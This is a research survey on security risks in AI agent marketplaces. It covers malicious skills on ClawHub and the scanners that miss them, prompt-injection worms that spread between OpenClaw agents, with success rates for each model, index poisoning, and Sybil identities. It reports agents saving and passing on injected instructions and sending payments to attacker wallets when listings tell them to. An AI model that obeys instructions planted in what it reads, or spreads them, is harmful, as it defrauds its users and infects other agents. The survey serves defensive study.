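The security firm Koi (2026) audited the whole ClawHub registry in early February 2026, when it was still small, and found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign it named ClawHavoc. Two academic teams searched larger collections. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, took 4,287 suspicious skills from two other registries, which list skills from public code repositories, and ran them in isolated environments stocked with fake passwords to see which would try to steal them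 or do other harm. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, searched ClawHub using an automatic scanner, test runs and manual review.

| Collection | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two registries, January (Liu and colleagues) | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| ClawHub, early February (Koi) | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| ClawHub, 16 February (Koi) | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
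| ClawHub, 20 April (Zhao and colleagues) | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The counts aren't strictly comparable, since each team used its own definition and methods. *SkillGate* (2026) cites 1,184 malicious packages for ClawHavoc alone, roughly 20% of the skills listed at the time. Even so, the malicious share of ClawHub clearly fell as the registry grew. The early figures come from a young market that one campaign had flooded, so it would be a mistake to quote them as the normal rate.

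A few publishers produced most of the malicious skills. Two accounts published 88% of those that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and one group published 54% of those in Liu and colleagues' data. The fakes on The Pirate Bay also came mostly from a few publishers. Deleting a few accounts can therefore remove many malicious skills, at least until the owners open new accounts. When Zhao and colleagues checked again in July, only 23 of their 627 skills were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious. Liu and colleagues reported 157 skills, and the registries removed all of them.

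These clean-ups were possible because the registries have operators. ClawHub lets almost anyone publish, but its staff can delete a skill and ban its author. A fully open market would have no one to do that, so malicious skills may stay available there longer than the ClawHub figures suggest.

### What the scanners miss

After the February reports, ClawHub began to screen skills automatically. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, still found five malicious skills available between February and May 2026. Two delivered programs that steal data from Macs. Two others were financial schemes of a kind that virus scanners are not built to detect. One posed as an adviser on banks and brokers and sent users to links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher kept the list of products on an outside website and could change the advice at any time without changing the skill,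 so the skill's hash would have stayed the same. The other scheme had agents pool their cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to help launch a token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price.

*MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills across seven registries. Of these, 262 were previously unknown and came from three registries that already had security checks.

Zhao and colleagues give an example of why such skills are hard to catch. A skill for editing presentations included an instruction to back up each finished file, and the backup script sent the file to a stranger's server. The instruction looks routine on its own, and many legitimate scripts send files over the internet, so a scanner has to check the instruction and the script together to detect the theft.

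Scanners also raise too many alarms. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) compared two scanners that ClawHub uses, each on about 84,000 skills. NVIDIA's scanner reported a problem of at least low risk in 91.4% of skills, and Tencent's did so in 55.2%. NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the skills. If about 1% of skills are malicious, as in Zhao and colleagues' data, at most about 1 in 50 of these warnings concerns a malicious skill. Some of the other warnings may point to real weaknesses, but users who see warnings on nearly half of all skills will soon ignore them. In *After the Party* (2026), Xiong and Zhang found that three scanners disagreed on 38% of the 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three had checked.

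Better scanners will not entirely solve this, because malicious skills are rare. On a test set that was half malicious, Zhao and colleagues' scanner caught 95% of the malicious skills, and 80% of its alarms were correct. On ClawHub, the researchers could confirm only 627 of the scanner's 2,473 alarms, about 25%. If the rest were false, the scanner wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the harmless skills, but there are so many of these that it still raised about three false alarms for every correct one, and someone has to sort them by hand.

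Users provide little help, as on KaZaA. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had no stars and no comments.

In June 2026 the security firm AIR tested these safeguards with a fake skill that did nothing worse than collect the user's email address. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, and AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed these numbers and that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The scanners' failure is more credible than the figure of 26,000, because another security firm, Trail of Bits, had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

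### Instructions that spread between agents

A language model receives one stream of text containing its principal's request, its standing instructions and whatever else it reads, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey. A message that can get an agent to do something can also get it to repeat the message to others, and each agent that complies becomes a new sender. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces this idea to Morris II, an experiment with AI email assistants, and to Prompt Infection, which showed that instructions could pass directly from one language model to another.

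Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works with OpenClaw agents on a private network. They ran 2,250 trials with five language models and three routes of infection: a web page, a skill and a direct message. A trial counted as a success only if the agent added the instruction to its standing instructions, carried it out after a restart and then passed it on in a later conversation.

| Language model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
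|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most dangerous route, probably because an agent expects to follow a skill's instructions. Allowing up to three attempts instead of one also raised the attack success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. These figures may not hold for other models, particularly the strongest ones of late 2026, which weren't tested.

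In a further test with chains of up to five agents, infections spread by skill reached an average of 4.8 agents and those spread by web page reached 4.1, because every agent in the chain received the same file. Infections spread by direct message reached only 3.0, because each agent reworded the message slightly as it passed it on, making the instruction vaguer and less commanding.

There is evidence of attempted attacks outside the laboratory, but little evidence of how often they succeed. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in early 2026 and soon had 1.5 million accounts belonging to only about 17,000 people. Tran cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injections on the forum in its first 72 hours, most of them from a single source.

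A polluted song spread much more slowly than a malicious message can spread among agents. Someone had to search for that title and download it from a shared folder. This often gave people time to catch it, although many missed the damage. In one exchange that Zhang and colleagues recorded, an agent received a malicious instruction and passed it to the next agent in under two minutes. The second agent didn't have to be looking for anything like it. KaZaA's viruses, which copied themselves into shared folders, are a closer parallel than its songs, but a person still had to open the file.

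It is less clear how far such a message would spread. Zhang and colleagues project that an infection could reach almost all of a network of 40,000 agents within seven or eight rounds of contact, if every agent used MiniMax-M2.5 and talked to five others per round. Even if people cleaned half of the infected agents in every round, between 37% and 58% would stay infected, depending on the model. But the projection assumes that all agents are equally well connected and equally easy to infect, so it fits a busy group chat better than a market where the buyer requests a file, pays and leaves. KaZaA's polluted songs, by contrast, spread through an actual network of millions of users.

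### Defences

**Sandboxing** means running an agent or a skill in a closed environment, with access only to the files and connections it needs. It is a defence against malicious skills and messages that spread between agents. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but none of the public configurations they examined had the necessary controls switched on. One likely reason is that people want the agent to use their files and accounts, which a strict sandbox prevents. Sandboxing also does not prevent bad advice. The financial adviser that Unit 42 found needed only to read a web page and recommend a link.

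**Separating data from instructions** is a defense against prompt injection. The simplest way is to train models to prioritize their standing instructions over anything they read, but *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* notes that models trained this way remain vulnerable. A stricter rule would forbid agents to change their standing instructions without a person's approval. This would have prevented the changes that the infections in Zhang and colleagues' tests depended on.

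Checking each action before it runs also helps, but it can leave the infection in place. Kimi-K2.5 saved the malicious instruction in 65% of trials, carried it out in only 48%, and passed it on in 55%. Some agents therefore infected others without carrying it out themselves. No such rule can fully cover skills, because a skill consists of instructions that the buyer wants the agent to follow. Such rules also don't help against false facts, which contain no instruction to block.

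**Provenance records** show where an item came from and who has changed it. They are most useful for training data and memories, where the harm appears late. If the crack detector fails, the engineering firm can find out which seller supplied the photographs, remove them and retrain the detector. An agent that records a source for every note can delete everything from a site that turns out to be malicious. But the firm has to notice the fault first, and an accurate record can point to a reputable source that somebody has poisoned. For example, the comments in Graf and colleagues' study would sit on genuine pages of ordinary websites.

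Another option for poisoned text is to have a language model rephrase the training documents. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the gibberish poison, but about two thirds of the false claims survived.

**Signatures** show which key approved an item and that nobody has altered it since. They help against impersonation. The group behind more than half of the malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' data published them under the names of well-known brands, and an agent that knew a brand's real key could have rejected them. But anyone can create a key and sign a malicious skill with it, so a valid signature from a stranger is little evidence that a skill is safe. Signatures are most useful to an agent that already knows whom it wants to buy from, and an agent that has just searched an open market for a new skill usually doesn't.

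## False listings in search and discovery

An agent looking for a new supplier starts from a list of names and descriptions. In an open market anyone can add to that list, so an attacker can mislead buyers without having any goods. On the file-sharing networks, a false listing required only a line of text, whereas a polluter who spread damaged songs had to store them and upload them over fast connections to everyone who asked.

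Index poisoning is the practice of filling an index with false listings. Liang, Naoumov and Ross explain in *The Index Poisoning Attack in P2P File Sharing Systems* that the file-sharing networks never checked whether a listed file existed. Most false listings gave the title of a popular song and a random string in place of the file's hash. Someone who clicked on one saw the message "more sources needed" while their software searched for a file that nobody had. They could try dozens of listings before giving up. A single computer could post thousands of false listings for one song.

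The attacker had to post every false listing itself, because nobody could download and share a file that didn't exist. This was a drawback compared with polluted songs, which ordinary users helped to spread.

### Decoys on FastTrack and Overnet

In 2005, Liang, Naoumov and Ross measured FastTrack, the network behind KaZaA, and Overnet, a distributed hash table with about a million computers. To let people search by title, Overnet hashed each word of a title separately. The computers whose numbers were closest to a word's hash kept a list of the files with that word in their titles. A second lookup found who had the chosen file.

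The researchers picked ten songs from the iTunes chart for each network and collected listings for an hour on FastTrack and an hour and a half on Overnet. The two sets of songs differed because the chart had changed in between.

To avoid downloading everything, the researchers sorted each song's versions by who had listed them. Some accounts listed far more versions of one song than any listener would want. If only these accounts listed a version, it probably didn't exist. If ordinary users listed it too, it was probably a polluted file that had spread. If only ordinary users listed it, it was probably good. The researchers checked this rule by trying to download 44,929 versions on FastTrack, and it was right for more than 96% of them.

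| | FastTrack, April 2005 | Overnet, June 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy accounts | 8,683 (under 7% of users) | 27 (0.2% of users) |
| Internet addresses they used | 624 | 26 |
| Their share of all listed copies | 77% | 58% |
| Songs under heavy attack | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Decoys among the copies of those songs | 65–95% | 50–90% |

Decoys here include polluted files and false listings, meaning listings for files that didn't exist. FastTrack had many of both, while nearly all of Overnet's decoys were false listings. The Overnet figures are rough estimates because the researchers' computers received only some of the listings.

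If 65% of copies are decoys, someone who picks at random needs about three attempts on average to find a good one. If 95% are decoys, the average rises to 20, and most people would stop well before that. An agent could make 20 attempts in seconds, but if it has to pay before each delivery, it loses money on every failed attempt, possibly to the attacker.

Attackers needed so few decoy accounts on Overnet partly because of its design. To attack one song, they only had to send false listings to the computers responsible for the words in its title. On FastTrack, they had to stay connected to many supernodes. Liang and colleagues note that this advantage could disappear for an attack on many titles at once. They also argue that a central index like Napster's is even easier to poison, because the attacker has to reach only one place. That is true of an unmaintained index, but a central operator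 can also delete false listings from that one place.

### Invented answers and redirected traffic

On Overnet, the attackers also became part of the index by giving their own computers numbers close to the hashes of words in the targeted titles, so searches for those words reached them. These computers made up new file identifiers for each search. When the researchers repeatedly queried two normal computers, they got no more than about 100 different identifiers from each, but the two inserted computers they tested kept returning new ones. The attack also affected any other song that shared a word with the target. The table above leaves out these invented answers, so the situation on Overnet was worse than it shows.

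At least one directory for AI agents has a similar design. *Usable Agent Discovery for Decentralized AI Systems* (Dazzi, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) notes that AGNTCY indexes agents with Kademlia, the type of hash table Overnet was based on. If computers in such a directory can choose their own numbers, an attacker could try to capture all searches for a particular skill.

A poisoned index can also harm people outside the network. If it lists a popular file at the address of a company's mail server, everyone who wants the file will try to connect to that server. Naoumov and Ross, in *Exploiting P2P Systems for DDoS Attacks*, tested this on their own web server, which was not part of Overnet. They posted false listings for 45 minutes, and connections from thousands of computers kept arriving for hours afterwards. Overnet did not check that the server was a member, and it kept the listings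 even after downloads failed. In another experiment, the replies overwhelmed their university's network.

An ERC-8004 registration file can likewise name a web address that belongs to somebody else, because buyers are left to check for themselves that a domain matches its agent. There are so few buyers at present that this would send little traffic to the address. A directory could prevent the problem by asking the owner of each address to confirm the listing.

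### Blocking the sources of false listings

One possible defence is to verify that whoever lists a file really has it. Liang and colleagues doubted that this would work, because an attacker could create real files, get them approved and then refuse to send them. They proposed scoring the sources of listings instead. Decoy operators typically controlled narrow blocks of internet addresses and could easily move from one address to another within a block, so the score applies to a whole block of 256 neighbouring addresses. The reputation of block *i* is

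*r*ᵢ = 1 / max_*T* (*W*ᵢ(*T*) / *y*ᵢ(*T*)),

where *W*ᵢ(*T*) is the number of copies of title *T* that the block lists, *y*ᵢ(*T*) is the number of its computers that list that title, and the maximum is over all titles. If four computers in a block list 2,000 copies of one song between them, that is 500 each, and the block's reputation is 0.002. A block whose users each list two copies scores 0.5.

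A cut-off of 0.005, which corresponds to 200 copies of one song per computer, flagged 53 blocks in the FastTrack data and left the other 62,403 unaffected. The separation is very clean, but it is not an independent test, because the flagged blocks contained 624 addresses, exactly as many as the researchers had already classified as decoys for listing so many versions of a song. The result mainly shows that the decoys came from a few places. The researchers also calculated the scores centrally and only sketched how supernodes could each score the blocks they saw and combine their results.

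The method relies on each attacker listing many copies from a few address blocks. An attacker who placed only a few listings in each of thousands of blocks would evade it. Liang and colleagues thought this would be too expensive, and in 2005 it probably was. In an agent registry, the nearest equivalent of an address block is the wallet that owns a group of identities, and creating another wallet is free.

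### Empty listings in agent registries

Agent registries already contain many listings that lead nowhere. Xiong and colleagues examined all 173,473 identities registered under ERC-8004 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base by 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that names at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
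| Registered in batches | 48% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| Owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

The paper's summary describes the services in the third row as "live", but the researchers only downloaded each registration file and checked whether it named a service. They didn't test the services, so the share of identities with a valid file and a working service is probably even lower. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study of ERC-8004, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which also found many registrations and little sign of operation.

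On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created nearly half of all identities. Some mass registration and concentrated ownership has an innocent explanation, though it may look suspicious. On Base, for example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. A rule that blocked heavy registrants, like the one for FastTrack, would have affected the platform's customers.

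Agents with many different owners may still not be independent. Ownership is spread much more evenly on BSC than on the other two blockchains, but 91% of BSC agents with usable descriptions advertise trading, and most of those descriptions come from two templates. Across all three blockchains, 77% of the agents with usable descriptions use one of 50 texts.

Most of these entries look like placeholders or mass-produced copies, whereas the decoys on FastTrack targeted people searching for particular songs. A search service can easily hide an identity that has no file. Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an identity is active, so that every service hides the same ones. This would remove a lot of clutter, but someone who wants to deceive buyers can still write a valid file and run a server that answers. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for agent registries, acknowledges a similar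 limit in its own website's health check, which shows that the process can respond but not that the registry behind it is working.

### How agents choose among listings

After a search returns a list of candidates, a language model usually picks one based on their names and descriptions. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested whether models choose evenly when every option can do the job. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Seven models answered each request five times, with a different tool at the top of the list each time.

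The researchers measured bias as

δ = ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|,

where *P*ᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool *i* and *K* is the number of tools. This is the fraction of choices that would have to change to make the split even. If one tool gets half of the choices and the other four get an eighth each, δ is 0.3. The average bias towards particular tools ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, depending on the model. The same measure for positions in the list ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. When no tool stood out, the models relied more on the order.

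The best predictor of a model's choice of tool was how closely the tool's description resembled the request, and small changes to a description could shift the choices considerably. Sellers write their own descriptions, so they can exploit this without making false claims. Further training on text full of one tool's details also made a model favour that tool more, which gives sellers a reason to spread such text across the web.

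Blankenstein and colleagues suggest first selecting the tools that can do the job and then picking one at random. This greatly reduced the bias in their tests, where every tool was genuine. But in an open market, random selection would favor whoever posts the most listings. If nine of the ten listings that pass the first step belong to one attacker, an agent choosing at random will pick one of the attacker's listings 90% of the time.

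In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents ordered Mexican food or hired building contractors for their customers. The buying agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the sellers' agents and paid for the offer they preferred. Most models strongly favored the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and seldom choosing the third. The researchers put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only about 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. This bias helps dishonest sellers, who can reply sooner if they have no real service and so no stock or prices to check.

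When the agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers (the value of orders that met their needs, minus what they paid) fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its drop may overstate its weakness. The extra results came from ordinary businesses, many of which didn't have what the customer wanted. Flooding an index with false listings could therefore hurt buyers even if no agent picked one.

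The same study tested manipulative restaurant descriptions. Some restaurants claimed fake awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Others planted instructions that told agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it. But GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to restaurants that planted instructions. The two small models also fell for fake awards and reviews. The stronger models seem to have learned to spot obvious manipulation, but they still preferred the first offer.

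Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, found a similar divide in a test involving payments. The listing for a payment service claimed that marketplace policy required agents to send money to a particular wallet, which belonged to the attacker. Louck tested each of eight models 180 times with versions of this text. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large used the attacker's wallet in 99% to 100% of trials, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Claude 3 Haiku is a small model, so resistance seems to depend more on training than on size. None of these three studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

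Louck also found weaknesses that don't depend on the model. CoralOS, a server for coordinating agents, and uAgents, Fetch.ai's software for building them, both accept entries from their registries without checking a signature. When Louck connected the real Fetch.ai software to a fake registry, it accepted the wrong address for an agent and sent a mock payment credential there. This attack always works, but only for someone who controls the registry or can redirect traffic meant for it. Misleading text is easier to plant, because every seller in an open registry writes its own entry.

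### Signed descriptions and test queries

A registry can stop this kind of impersonation by signing its responses. Louck built a filter that sits between agents and the services they use, and accepts a registry's response only if it has a valid signature and is less than 30 seconds old. The filter blocked the fake registries for both CoralOS and Fetch.ai, and raised no false alarms on 10,000 harmless requests. It won't work until registries start signing their responses, and it would still accept responses signed with a stolen key and misleading descriptions signed by the real registry.

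Sellers can sign their own descriptions too, as in the short-lived listings that Wang and colleagues propose. As with signed skills, the signature shows which key signed a claim and when, but not whether the claim is true. A registry's certificate has the same limit. In the *OpenAgenet* design, a registrar checks that an entry has the right format and that the applicant controls the identity, and the system then issues a signed credential. A seller that controls its identity but lies about its skills would pass. A cheated buyer can later use the signature to prove who made the claim, but this does little to deter a seller who plans to abandon the key.

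Expiry dates remove the listings of sellers who have shut down or changed what they offer, but they are less effective against deliberate fraud. Overnet's listings also expired unless renewed every hour or so, and the decoy operators renewed theirs.

Even an honest, recent listing can lead to an agent that isn't ready to work. Dazzi and colleagues simulated a network of 4,096 agents on 2,048 computers, with no attackers. Idle agents went to sleep and took time to restart. When agents slept often, whether the chosen agent was awake mattered more than how efficiently the network found it.

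A buyer can check readiness and basic ability with a test query. Before it pays for a large job, the engineering firm's agent could send a few photographs that the firm has already labelled and compare the answers. This would expose listings whose sellers don't exist, are offline or can't do the work at all. The test is less effective against a seller who recognises it, or who answers it with a good model and does the paid job with a cheaper one. Test photographs that look like ordinary work make both tactics harder, but the buyer needs a supply of them with known answers, and each one is useless as a test once the seller has seen it.

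## Cheap identities and the Sybil attack

A seller who fails a test query can come back under a new name, or trade under a hundred names from the start. An identity in an open market is usually a cryptographic key, and a computer can make a new one in a fraction of a second. Identities that look independent but secretly belong to one party are called Sybil identities. Their owner can use them to post praise for one another in a reputation registry, and to defeat any safeguard that relies on agreement among independent parties. If the engineering firm's agent asks three sellers to label the same photographs and trusts the majority, a party that runs all three can supply the same wrong label three times.

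### Why strangers are hard to count

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether a computer on a network of strangers can tell how many separate parties it is dealing with. Its model favors defenders by assuming that every message arrives on time and nobody can forge a signature. Even so, without a trusted authority to certify identities, the computer can judge a new identity only by testing it directly or by relying on identities it has already accepted to vouch for it.

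A test has to demand something that one party could not easily do twice at once. Douceur considers limits on communication, storage and computation. The tester might accept only replies that arrive within a short time, or ask each identity to store a large amount of random data and then spot-check it. For computation, the tester sends each identity a random number *y* and asks for values *x* and *z* such that

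the last *n* bits of hash(*x* | *y* | *z*) are all zero.

The only way to find them is trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, while the tester needs just one hash to check the answer.

Such tests measure resources rather than the number of parties. The tester can't demand more than the weakest honest participant can manage, so an attacker with *ρ* times that participant's resources can pass as *ρ* identities.

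The tests must also happen simultaneously. Suppose the puzzle takes an ordinary laptop ten seconds, and an attacker has the computing power of 100 laptops. The attacker can pass as 100 identities if the buyer tests everyone in the same ten seconds, but as 864,000 if the buyer tests newcomers as they arrive over a day, because the same machines can solve new puzzles every ten seconds. Tests of storage are a partial exception, because the buyer can keep asking for pieces of the stored data and drop any identity that has deleted its share. But the data has to fill most of each participant's disk, which leaves little room for other work.

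Vouching doesn't solve the problem. If a buyer accepts anyone whom ten accepted identities vouch for, an attacker with ten accepted identities can add as many more as it likes. Honest participants can also vouch for an attacker's false identities, unless they all run their tests at the same time. On a network with 10,000 honest participants, an attacker with one weak computer could pass ten participants' tests under one name, then another ten participants' tests under a second name, and so on until it had 1,000 accepted names. Some later designs, such as *AgentValve* by Zhang and colleagues, therefore limit the total trust that an attacker's identities can receive, however many there are.

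Douceur concludes that these methods work only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at once, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of bad participants. No large network is likely to meet these conditions. Tests can still raise an attacker's costs, since an attacker who needs 100 laptops for 100 identities has to pay for them. But agent markets are a poor place for such tests. Their participants range from hobbyists to firms with data centres, and computing power is one of the goods on sale, so an attacker can rent what it needs for a few minutes.

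Douceur also points out that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. For example, a central authority allocates internet addresses, which helps to explain why scoring blocks of addresses worked on FastTrack. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers on the subject and found that about half either recommended certification or offered no solution.

### The price of distrusting newcomers

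Whitewashing means dropping a name with a bad record and starting again under a new one. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study it with a game. Players meet in random pairs and can see the full record of each other's current name. If both deal honestly, each gains 1. Someone who cheats an honest partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains. Before each round, anyone can take a new name for free.

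Suppose a seller makes ten deals, and compare a market that trusts newcomers with one where established traders cheat every newcomer once:

| Seller's behaviour | Newcomers trusted | Newcomers cheated once |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, keeps one name | 10 | 8 |
| Cheats, then takes a new name | 20 | 5 |

If buyers trust newcomers, the whitewasher cheats in every deal and earns twice as much as the honest seller. In the harsher market, the honest seller loses 1 in the first deal and gains 1 in each of the other nine. The whitewasher loses 1 after every change of name and can cheat only in every second deal. The honest seller now earns more, but only because honest newcomers put up with bad treatment, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues.

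The example leaves out what established sellers gain from cheating newcomers. It also leaves out sellers who know which deal will be their last and can profit from cheating on it. ERC-8004 identities can be transferred, so a departing seller has some reason to protect a good record that somebody might buy, but the buyer could be a cheat.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than dues as long as names are free. With dues, the market loses about 5% of what full cooperation would yield if a tenth of the players leave each round, and about 14% if a quarter leave. In theory, players could trust all newcomers and stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would ruin the market for everybody.

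In practice, the dues newcomers face are usually milder. New sellers on eBay accepted lower prices, and newcomers trading cards for the game Magic had to send theirs first. The model suggests that a discount is better than restricting newcomers to small orders, because the buyer gains what the seller gives up.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated whitewashing with language models. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest party ran some of the sellers, advertised poor cars as good ones, and wrote each seller's listings in a different style. When a seller's reputation score fell below 0.3, the party replaced that seller's name with a new one that started at 0.8. With three fake sellers, the fakes took less than 5% of revenue. With nine, they took 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model, and bids fell from about ten per round to six.

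The buyers avoided most of the fakes but also bought much less, probably in part because only three honest sellers remained. In a test with six fake sellers, instructing the buyers to compare each car's price and description and its seller's score cut the fakes' share of revenue by about 30%. The starting score of 0.8 was generous. A lower one would have made whitewashing less attractive but would also have put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

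### Sybil identities in BitTorrent

Mainline DHT, a hash table that BitTorrent programs use to find other downloaders, let every computer choose its own identity. Wang and Kangasharju, in *Real-World Sybil Attacks in BitTorrent Mainline DHT*, estimated that the DHT contained about 300,000 Sybil identities by late 2011.

From December 2010, the researchers sampled a random part of the network every 30 minutes. To find Sybils, they searched for random identities that almost certainly didn't exist. An honest computer would reply with the closest identities it knew, but a Sybil operator would claim to have the identity they were searching for. The researchers also searched for made-up file hashes close to their own computers' identities, and recorded who came looking for the files.

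One operator, using a few computers rented from Amazon, ran 56% of the Sybils. It could run so many because it kept no record of them and made up an identity for each reply. Another 27% came from addresses at a large internet provider, which seemed to be directing its customers to copies of files within its own network.

Wang and Kangasharju saw no overtly malicious behaviour, and the Amazon operator seemed to be monitoring what people published. But the same methods could hide or replace files. Twenty well-placed Sybils could make up over 90% of the contacts a searcher received, according to earlier research that Wang and Kangasharju cite. They suggest checking that a computer gives the same identity each time, which would force operators to keep records and so raise their costs.

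### Sybils that can hold a conversation

BitTorrent's Sybils only had to answer a few kinds of automated message. Posing as a crowd of people took much more work because somebody had to write what each of them said, but a language model can now do that writing for thousands of identities.

Tran reports that Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts appeared within about two weeks of its opening in January 2026. The security firm Wiz found the forum's database open to anyone, and its *Hacking Moltbook* gives a count of 17,000 owners, who had an average of 88 accounts each. A simple script could register accounts without limit, and nothing checked whether an "agent" was an AI or a person. But *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 185,000 accounts, roughly 12% of the total, had posted or commented.

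Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) give a very different picture in *Form Without Function*, using public data collected up to 9 March. They found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to Moltbook agents, nearly all with exactly one agent. They conclude that there were no bot farms, but the data can't establish this. About 71% of the X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers. Some of these accounts may belong to people who joined X just to register an agent. But anyone who can open many X accounts can also own many agents, so Moltbook's check is only as strong as X's.

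*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found direct evidence of coordination. Four accounts had written 32% of the comments in an early dataset, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one script ran them. Their wording didn't reveal the coordination, because their comments were more varied than those of typical accounts.

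*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for signs of Sybil accounts: copied text, matching hours of activity, numbered names and accounts that replied to themselves. It found at least one of these signs in 13.7% of 27,270 agents, and one message appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. The true share of Sybil accounts could be lower, because unrelated agents with the same instructions could also produce copies, or higher, because a careful operator would avoid them.

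On 8 February, Moltbook limited new accounts to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, a mild form of dues. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average newcomer's first-day activity fell by 88%. But the average number of posts barely changed, and nearly three times as many accounts joined in the period after the change as in the one before, so total first-day posts rose from about 93,000 to 245,000. The limit may not have caused the rise in new accounts, but a limit per account does little to restrain someone who can open more accounts.

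Later that month, Moltbook began to require agents to solve a maths puzzle before a post became public. The share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8% to 16%. At the same time, the forum relaxed its rules on following other agents, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase. But it didn't stop the spam, and a puzzle that language models can solve is little obstacle to someone who runs a thousand of them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) also describes people who got around the forum's checks to run large spam and prompt-injection campaigns.

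Bots can also use the name of an agent that people already trust. In one week of October 2026, bots using the name of a popular AI agent visited an online marketplace 414,210 times. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that they were trying stolen passwords on the sign-in page and that every attempt returned an error. They made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that the security firm Cequence counted across five industries that week. Cequence's counts don't cover the whole web, so the ratio may not be typical.

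Pogorelec also describes a genuine agent that posed as an ordinary desktop browser on a telephone company's website. A browser update exposed it, because nearly all of the agent's traffic switched to the new version within 48 hours, while the company's customers took about two weeks.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, classifies both impersonation and Sybil attacks as spoofing, but the two attacks need different remedies. Signatures help against impersonators, but a Sybil operator can sign correctly under each of its names.

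### Ways to make identities costly

If a market can't count its participants, it can at least make each new identity harder to obtain. Every method of doing this excludes some honest people, and some methods also reduce privacy.

| Method | Who is shut out | What a determined attacker pays | Privacy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Sellers who earn little | The fee for each name | A payment record |
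| Stake | People without spare money | Lost interest, plus any deposits forfeited | A payment record |
| Proof of work | People with slow computers | Electricity and rented machines | Almost none |
| Proof of personhood | People who can't enrol in person | Payments to people who enrol on the attacker's behalf | Attendance at enrolment |
| Credential tied to a legal person | People without accepted documents | Shell companies or stolen documents | Legal identity, at least to the verifier |

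To deter cheating, an entry fee must exceed what a seller can earn under a new name before buyers learn to avoid it. If a fake dataset brings in $50 before the first bad review, a $5 fee will hardly deter its seller. But the median regular seller on Base earned only $2.50 in a month, so the same fee would take two months of that seller's income. Friedman and Resnick show that when people differ in wealth, even the best fee will often keep out some poor participants and still fail to deter the richest cheats.

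A stake is a deposit that a trader loses if somebody proves misconduct. Honest traders get it back, so it can be larger than a fee. At 5% interest, a $100 stake costs $5 a year. A thousand names would tie up $100,000, but the attacker recovers the money unless somebody proves misconduct. Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit, unlike a fee, therefore needs an authority to decide when to keep it. Misconduct is also hard to prove when the names only clutter search results.

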